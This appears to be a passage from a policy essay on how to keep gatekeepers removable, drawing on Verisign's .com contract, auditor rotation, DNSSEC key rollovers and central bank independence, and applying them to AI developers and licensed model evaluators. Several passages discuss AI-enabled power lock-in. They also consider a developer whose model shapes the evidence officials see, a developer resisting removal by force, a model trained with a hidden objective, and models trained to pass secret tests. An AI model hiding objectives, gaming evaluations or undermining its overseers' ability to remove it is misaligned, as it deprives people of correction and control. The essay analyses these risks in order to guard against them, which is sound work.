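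Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could make it technically possible for an institution to pursue almost any set of values for millions of years or longer. Keeping a government in power is much harder than preserving a record accurately, and the institution would first need military and economic dominance, or an agreement among most of the world's powers to defend it. They don't argue that such an institution is likely, and a voluntary access programme for a cyber model is very far from being one.

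Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, considers lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no detailed technical report supported it. Riedel, whose informal notes Karnofsky had used, later helped write *AGI and lock-in*, which answers some of the technical doubts but not the political question of how one group would win control.

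Howard gave another reason to doubt that a few trusted parties could keep control. A model is a list of numbers, and anyone who steals it can copy it almost for free. He expected criminals, governments and large companies to get the strongest models through bribery, blackmail or theft, or by training their own. Ordinary people would be left without access, as he feared, but the trusted parties would also lose their monopoly. Having hundreds of groups with dangerous models would be a different serious problem.

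80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that people who gained power through AI would probably use it to protect their position, so any harm could last a very long time. Control that ended after twenty years could still do great harm, because that is long enough to rewrite a constitution and imprison most of the opposition.

### How AI developers differ from credit bureaus

The credit and identity cases fit the middle of the argument fairly well. Mortgage lenders kept buying Equifax's reports after the breach because the rules required them, and the IRS kept using ID.me after promising to move away from face recognition. Each overseer weighed immediate disruption against harm that mostly fell on other people. A government that ran its tax office on one company's AI would face the same choice.

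| | Credit bureaus and identity systems | Developers of the strongest AI |
|---|---|---|
| What makes leaving hard | Years of records, and rules that require a particular provider | Work and products built around a model, though rival models have often been good enough |
| How fast the advantage fades | Slowly, because old records stay useful | In months, unless the model helps build a better one |
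| What a thief gains | Copies of the files, but not the bureau's position | The model's abilities |
| Can it do its overseer's work? | No | Some of it already |
| Could it resist removal by force? | No | Not now, but perhaps if its models ran weapons or vital systems |

Two of these differences make AI developers easier to remove than credit bureaus. A ten-year-old payment record still helps a lender, but almost nobody would choose a two-year-old model for difficult work. An AI developer's rivals also sell models that can do many of the same tasks, whereas a new credit bureau would start with almost no files.

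The last two differences matter more if AI keeps improving. The removal rule compared the harm a gatekeeper does with the cost of replacing it, and assumed that the designator could act on its decision. Equifax could protest to GAO about the IRS contract, but it couldn't write the agency's legal advice, run its computers or send anyone to stop the suspension. An AI developer might one day provide both the legal advice and the computing as a normal part of its business. If its model also analysed the evidence against it, officials might never learn that they had a reason to remove the developer.

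A company could also keep control by force, but that is a more distant possibility. Today's AI developers depend on electricity, chips, banks and courts, and a government can cut off any of these. To resist, a company would need a great deal of automated military or industrial power that its own government couldn't switch off. Officials would also have to ignore this growing power for some time, or want it for themselves.

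### Nobody can recall a model from the public

An open release can also be irreversible, because nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. If the model turns out to help with making a virus, its developer can publish a safer version, but the old one will stay in circulation. A government can lift a restriction as long as the companies still obey the government.

Howard answered that most people aren't criminals, and that society would be safer if the world's experts on security and biological weapons could all work with the full models. This is a good argument about software, where one person's repair can protect everyone, but it works less well for biology, where a single attacker could kill many people before anyone had a vaccine.

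He also advised regulators to wait, writing "We have time", and cited an analysis that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%. Progress since then has made that estimate a poor reason to wait.

Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), whose author works on AI safety, makes a more cautious case for spreading AI's power. It accepts that the risks are real but points out that governments have often used real threats to take away people's freedoms. Soviet spies were in America during the McCarthy period, and the surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden revealed were partly aimed at real terrorists, but the essay argues that the loss of freedom wasn't justified in either case. Control by a few companies, or by AI itself, may be the "default path", but the essay regards it as a choice that people and legislators can refuse.

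The comparison with surveillance has limits, because a government can cancel a surveillance programme or an AI restriction after a scandal but can't cancel an epidemic. This favours starting with restrictions on the few AI abilities that could kill very large numbers of people, as long as someone outside the companies can still lift them.

The dangers of restricting AI and of spreading it both depend on how closely other developers follow the leaders. If open models stay six to nine months behind, a few companies probably can't keep a decisive advantage, but dangerous abilities will reach everyone within a year. If they fall several years behind, these abilities will spread more slowly, but the leaders' power will be harder to challenge. Companies that keep their best models internal would make the larger gap more likely, and outsiders might not notice how large it had become. The public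 learns about those models mostly from anonymous employees, mathematical proofs the models have helped to produce, and incidents that companies have had to explain.

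## Ways to keep a gatekeeper removable, and what they cost

A gatekeeper is easiest to replace before anyone depends on it, so the time to prepare for its removal is when it is designated. Preparation costs money even in years when the gatekeeper behaves well, and some kinds also make an honest gatekeeper easier to bully.

### Expiry dates

Verisign keeps the central register of web addresses ending in .com and collects a fee on each one. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's names, designates it as the sole operator, and ICANN's *COM Registry Agreement* (2024) runs until 30 November 2030. That date means little, because the contract then renews unless all of the following have happened:

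1. ICANN has notified Verisign of a fundamental breach of certain duties.
2. Verisign has failed to put it right within 30 days.
3. An arbitrator or court has ruled against Verisign.
4. Verisign has failed to comply with the ruling, normally within ten days.

Verisign could therefore break the contract and lose the case, yet keep .com as long as it obeyed the ruling. A rival that offered to do the work for half the price could not compete for it. According to ICANN (2024), the US government's own agreement with Verisign also renews every six years unless the Commerce Department gives notice 120 days ahead.

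Murphy (2024) reported in *Verisign has much to be thankful for as .com contract renewed* that Verisign may raise its .com price by 7% in four of the contract's six years. If it uses every increase, the price will rise by 31%. Murphy also reported that Verisign made a profit of $786 million in 2024, about half of its $1.56 billion revenue.

Internet News' *VeriSign Retains Control of .com* (2012) credited Verisign with running .com's servers without interruption since 1999. But in September 2003, Verisign began sending people who mistyped a .com address to its own search page. ICANN made it stop, Verisign sued, and their settlement led to a new .com contract in 2006.

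In 2005 ICANN invited bids to run .net, Verisign's other large register. Verisign beat four rivals, but the competition brought the yearly price of an address down from $6 to $4.25. A register can also change operators, as .org did in 2003 when Verisign handed it to a nonprofit. The .com contract requires Verisign to keep a copy of its data with an outside agent so that a successor could take over. The practical means of removing Verisign from .com are therefore largely in place, but ICANN has signed away the right to use them.

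In 2025 the US government moved in the opposite direction with some foreign-owned chip factories in China. It had restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022 but given the South Korean companies Samsung and SK hynix a waiver. In 2023 it extended the waiver by widening their existing status as "validated end users", which lets suppliers ship them approved equipment without a licence. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), officials said at the time that they wanted to avoid disrupting the supply of chips. By 2025 officials were calling the arrangement a loophole.

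The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) ended validated end-user status for three companies with factories in China. It took effect on 31 December, four months after it was announced. One of the three was Intel's former operation in Dalian, which SK hynix had bought. The bureau expected the change to bring 1,000 more licence applications a year.

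The factories kept their equipment. Business Recorder (2025) reported a day before the status ended that Washington had granted Samsung and SK hynix licences covering 2026. In DIGITIMES, Lee reported a similar one-year approval for the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. The two Korean companies must apply again every year from 2027, according to SiliconANGLE's *Samsung, SK Hynix receive US approval to ship American chipmaking gear* (2025).

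If officials do nothing, Verisign keeps .com, but the chip factories lose their supplies. A yearly licence therefore makes removal very easy, but it also makes planning hard, because a chip factory takes years to pay for itself. Officials publicly called the old status a loophole, but the bureau gave no grounds in the rule that ended it and did not have to consult anyone first. A government that decides every year whether a factory may buy equipment can ask its owner for a favour each time. The rule does not prevent this, though there is no evidence that Washington has done it.

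### Forced rotation

A gatekeeper whose term expires can still be reappointed. EU law is stricter with auditors, and since June 2016 has required banks, insurers and listed companies to change audit firm after ten years. Member states may extend this limit to 20 years if the company invites bids, or 24 if two firms share the audit. The old firm then cannot audit the company again for four years. The company can replace the firm without anyone having to accuse it of wrongdoing, and the firm knows that a competitor will soon look through its work.

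The best evidence comes from Italy, which required companies to change auditors every nine years well before the EU rule existed. Mara Cameran, Jere Francis, Antonio Marra and Angela Pettinicchio (2015) studied fees and working hours there in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* Outgoing auditors charged about 7% more than normal in their last year. Their successors charged 16% less in the first year while working 17% more hours, then raised their fees enough to more than recover the discount. Companies' reported profits were less reliable in the first three years after a change, probably because the new auditors were still learning the business.

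Another Italian study, by Cameran, Annalisa Prencipe and Marco Trombetta (2016), found that auditors became more cautious in the last three years before they had to leave. That could be because a successor was about to check their work, or because they knew the client better by then. In Spain, which had a rotation rule for a few years around 1990, Emiliano Ruiz-Barbadillo and colleagues (2009) found no evidence that the rule made auditors more willing to warn that a client might fail. All these studies infer audit quality from published accounts, which is a rough method, but none of them provides strong evidence for rotation.

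Rotation hasn't produced more audit firms either. KPMG took over the Barclays audit in 2017 after PwC and its predecessors had held it for 120 years, but both firms are among the four largest. Britain's competition authority found in 2019 that those four audited 97% of the country's 350 largest listed companies. Grant Thornton, a midsize firm, stopped bidding for such clients in 2018 because bids were expensive and it rarely won.

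Forced rotation works badly when there are few candidates. If a company must drop one of four firms and has ruled out another by hiring it as a consultant, it can choose between only two, and each of them knows it has only one competitor.

### Practising the change

Changing auditors every ten years at least gives companies some practice at replacing them. The internet's domain name system is a better example of rehearsal, because ICANN replaces the system's most important cryptographic key even when nothing is wrong with it.

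When someone types a web address, a server called a resolver looks up where to find the site. Internet providers run most resolvers. Many resolvers use DNSSEC to check digital signatures on the answers. The root key, which is the key for the whole system, signs the key for .com, which signs the key for a particular site, so a resolver has to store only the root key. If ICANN changes the root key and a resolver doesn't have the new one, its users can't reach anything.

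*Roll, Roll, Roll your Root* (Müller, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) describes how most resolvers update themselves. ICANN publishes the new key with a signature from the old one. A resolver begins to trust the new key after seeing it for 30 days in a row, so a thief who briefly controls the old key can't immediately get resolvers to trust a new one. ICANN later starts signing with the new key and revokes the old one some months afterwards.

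ICANN first used a root key in 2010 and was supposed to replace it after about five years, but some engineers doubted that it should. In a 2014 discussion (Kolkman 2014, *planned vs. emergency*), David Conrad of ICANN listed the objections: nothing was wrong with the key, the ceremony was expensive, somebody might make a mistake, and the change would probably break things. Olaf Kolkman replied that regular changes stop bad habits from becoming entrenched. According to slides from ENOG, a network operators' group, ICANN's main reason for replacing the key was "operational preparedness", because it would rather practise in normal conditions than after a theft.

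ICANN planned the first key change for 11 October 2017. Shortly before, some resolvers had begun to report which keys they held. According to CircleID (2017), 6% to 8% of those reporting had only the old key and would have stopped working after the change. Engineers had designed the plan to allow for a delay, and ICANN postponed the change two weeks before it was due. ICANN (2017) said the change could affect 750 million people, but that was everyone whose resolver checked signatures, and most of those resolvers were ready.

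After a year of investigation, ICANN made the change on 11 October 2018. ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported a few problems, well short of the level at which ICANN had agreed to reverse the change. Müller and colleagues later confirmed that most users had noticed nothing. After ICANN revoked the old key in January 2019, requests for the root's keys unexpectedly rose to 1.15 billion a day at the servers Verisign runs, 75 times the level before the change, according to Verisign's *Unexpected Effects of the 2018 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2019).

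The second replacement took place on 11 October 2026. That July, ICANN had reported that over 95% of reporting resolvers had the new key. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found only isolated failures, including mail servers on older software and a home router that had only the old key. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), ICANN said the change had gone to plan and that it was looking into reports of affected systems. ICANN will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

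ICANN now intends to change the key every three years, according to slides presented at DNS-OARC, although its security committee, SSAC, once found no consensus on how often to change it. At the next change, ICANN will also switch to a different type of key, and it proposes keeping both types in use for about two years (ICANN, 2026).

These rehearsals were much easier than an emergency would be. Operators had 21 months to prepare for the 2026 change, but they might have days after a theft. PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) sets out ICANN's separate plan for emergencies, but ICANN has never had to use such a plan on the live system. Nobody has practised replacing ICANN itself, and the automatic method needs the help of whoever holds the old key. If ICANN refused to sign its successor's key, operators around the world would have to install that key by other means.

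### A second supplier that is already working

Approving a second supplier is cheap, but it does little to make the first one easier to remove. A company with approval but no customers has no reason to keep trained staff, and nobody knows whether its systems work until they are needed. The IRS had tested its connection to Experian a year before it dropped Equifax and still needed time to start the service. The Pentagon, which had relied on Claude alone for some of its work, needed seven months to move to other models.

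Even a supplier that is already operating may be unable to produce much more. In October 2004 British regulators suspended the licence of a contaminated flu vaccine factory in Liverpool that was due to supply about half of America's doses that winter. The other main manufacturer was already running at full capacity and could add only a few million doses. American officials asked healthy adults to skip the vaccine.

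Having more than two suppliers makes it easier to replace one. If two suppliers share the work equally and one leaves, the other has to double its output. With three, each remaining supplier has to increase its output by half, and with five, by a quarter. But each extra supplier has its own fixed costs, and a small market may not support five.

A new supplier also needs the old one's records. Until 1993, an American business that changed telephone companies lost its toll-free number, which it might have printed on every advertisement. Brian Viard's *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?* (2007) found that AT&T's profit margins on toll-free service fell once customers could take their numbers with them. Many customers benefited without switching, because AT&T now risked losing them.

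Records can be harder to move than phone numbers. A successor has to be able to read them, and the only way to find out whether it can is to try. Every extra copy of a sensitive file also gives hackers another opportunity to steal it.

### When does a public alternative help?

A public service can limit a private gatekeeper's power only if people can use the service for the same purpose. When Brazil's central bank launched Pix, an instant payment system, in November 2020, it required every bank with more than 500,000 customer accounts to offer Pix and made it free for individuals. Most Brazilian adults soon used it. Sweden's proposed state identity would not be guaranteed to work as a substitute unless banks and shops also had to accept it.

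The public service must also be good enough to use and able to handle a rush of new customers. Login.gov had millions of accounts, but for years it lacked the certification that the IRS needed, so it posed little threat to ID.me. The service needs its own budget and technology, too. A public evaluator of AI models would not be much of an alternative if it ran on a developer's computers or hired that developer's former staff for every senior job.

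Taxpayers have to fund such a service even when few people use it. Brazil's central bank also has a conflict of interest, because it regulates the companies that Pix competes with. In July 2025 the US government opened a trade investigation into, among other things, whether Brazil was favouring its own payment service over American ones.

### The case against easy removal

In 1686 King James II wanted a court to confirm that he could excuse people from obeying certain laws. He dismissed several judges who disagreed, and the remaining judges and their new colleagues ruled in his favour. Parliament responded in 1701 by making these gatekeepers harder to remove, with a law that let judges keep their posts as long as they behaved well.

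Central bankers have similar protection because governments like low interest rates before elections. In March 2021 Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, dismissed the central bank's governor, Naci Ağbal, two days after a large rise in interest rates. The next governor cut them. Inflation rose from about 16% at the time of the dismissal to 85% in October 2022. Rising energy prices contributed, but most economists also blamed the cuts.

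Any gatekeeper whose work can embarrass whoever designated it has the same problem. An AI evaluator that the president could dismiss at will would hesitate to fail a model from a company the president liked, even if the company bribed no one. Making the evaluator impossible to remove would solve this, but the public would then be unable to replace a bad evaluator, which is the problem with Verisign's contract.

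The two aims conflict less than they seem to, because removal can be easy in practice without being at somebody's whim. A working second supplier and portable records lower the cost of replacing a gatekeeper. They don't give an official any new power to dismiss it. That power needs limits of its own:

- The law states the grounds in advance.
- Someone other than the official who wants the removal decides.
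- The decision comes with reasons, and the gatekeeper can appeal.
- Everyone knows beforehand who will take over the work.

In the euro area, a government may dismiss the head of its national central bank only for serious misconduct or inability to do the job, and the governor can challenge the dismissal at the EU's Court of Justice. Latvia suspended its governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, in 2018 during a bribery investigation. The court overturned the suspension a year later because Latvia had not shown it enough evidence, and Rimšēvičs returned to work until his term ended. In 2023 a Latvian court convicted him of bribery. A fair removal procedure will sometimes keep the wrong person in office for a while.

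### A licence to evaluate frontier models

Suppose a law required developers to have their most powerful models tested by a licensed evaluator, as one of the proposed AI bills would. The licence could look like this:

| Part of the licence | Terms |
|---|---|
| Length | Four years, followed by an open competition that the holder may enter |
| Grounds for withdrawal | Hiding or altering a finding, taking undisclosed money from a developer, careless security, or repeatedly missing serious dangers |
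| Who decides | A panel outside the Commerce Department, whose members serve fixed terms that end in different years; written reasons within 60 days and an appeal to a court |
| Reserve evaluator | CAISI, the government's own testing centre, which repeats some private evaluations every year |
| Handover | 90 days, or at once after a security breach, using records that the evaluator has kept with an outside agent |

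A four-year licence is long enough for the evaluator to recoup the cost of hiring specialists, and it means the evaluator doesn't have to please officials every year. The panel would also have to judge the competition for the licence, because otherwise the Commerce Department could get rid of an honest evaluator by waiting for the licence to end. The law should say that the licence can never be withdrawn because the evaluator failed a model or criticised the government.

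Incompetence is the hardest ground for removal to prove, because nobody knows how many dangers an evaluator should have found. The panel could plant some dangers and check whether the evaluator finds them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed, but it could only put questions to the model and couldn't see its inner workings or training data, so a fair test has to give every evaluator the same access.

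A few planted dangers aren't enough on their own to decide whether to remove an evaluator. Suppose a good evaluator finds each one 90% of the time, a careless one finds each 60% of the time, and the panel holds a hearing when an evaluator misses at least three out of ten. The panel would call in the careless evaluator 83% of the time, but also the good one 7% of the time. That 7% is tolerable for a hearing but far too high for automatic dismissal.

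The reserve costs more than the paperwork. Suppose six developers each need six evaluations a year at $2 million apiece, or $72 million in total. Three private evaluators do 12 each, and every developer works with two of them. If one evaluator leaves, each developer still has at least one that knows its systems, but the remaining two have to do 18 evaluations each instead of 12.

To prepare for a removal, each evaluator keeps enough staff for 15 evaluations. If spare capacity for one evaluation costs half as much as a real one, the nine spare places cost $9 million a year. CAISI also repeats six evaluations to check whether the private evaluators are missing things, which costs another $12 million. After a removal, the two remaining evaluators do 30 evaluations, and CAISI stops repeating work and does the other six. Together, the spare capacity and repeated evaluations add $21 million, or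 29%, to the annual cost. A levy on all the developers could pay for everything, so that no evaluator depended on keeping one client happy.

Once a year, an evaluator should also stop working with one developer for a month while the other evaluators take over using its records. This would reveal missing passwords and unreadable files before the evaluator actually had to be replaced. If an evaluator is dismissed, the approvals it has already given could stay in force while its successors recheck them, starting with the most dangerous models. Chrome phased out Symantec's certificates in a similar way.

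The plan has weak points. Three good evaluators may not exist. The records would include secret tests, and a developer that obtained those tests could train its models to pass them. A president could fill the panel with friends as members' terms ended, though this would take several years.

### A gatekeeper that refuses to go

A more powerful gatekeeper can resist removal, but an evaluator can do little to resist because its reports are worthless once the law stops recognising them.

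In 1833 President Andrew Jackson decided to stop keeping the government's money in the Second Bank of the United States, and dismissed a Treasury secretary who refused to carry out the order. The bank's president, Nicholas Biddle, cut its lending sharply, partly in the hope that struggling businesses would force Congress to renew its charter. Firms failed and many people petitioned Washington, but Congress didn't give in. Only Congress could renew the charter, so the bank had to close as a national institution when it expired in 1836.

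Today's AI developers also depend on things a government can cut off, such as electricity and chips, and the government can require them to stay dependent as a condition of approval. If a developer later stopped needing those supplies from others, there might be nobody left who could enforce the condition.
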